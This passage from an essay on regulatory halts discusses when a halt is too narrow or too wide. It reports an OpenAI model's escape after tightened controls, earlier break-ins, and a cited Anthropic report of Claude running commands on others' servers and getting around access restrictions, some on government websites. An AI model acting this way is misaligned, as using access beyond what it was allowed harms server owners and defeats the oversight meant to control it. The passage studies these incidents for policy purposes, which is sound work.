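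A halt is probably too narrow if a similar incident happens outside it, or if one happens inside it after the operator has made the required repair. OpenAI's September escape was such a warning, because the company had already tightened its controls once. Another warning sign is that searches keep finding new routes to the same result. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that its earlier reports had not covered, in which Claude had run commands on other people's servers or got around access restrictions, some of them on government websites. These cases were much milder than the July break-ins, so they justified wider checks more than a wider halt.

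A halt is probably too wide if good searches keep finding nothing, if the regulator has to exempt a large share of the work, or if halted developers can't find anything to repair. If the harm comes from an activity the halt didn't cover, as at Chevron's Frade field, extending the halt to more operators won't help, and the regulator needs to stop that activity instead.
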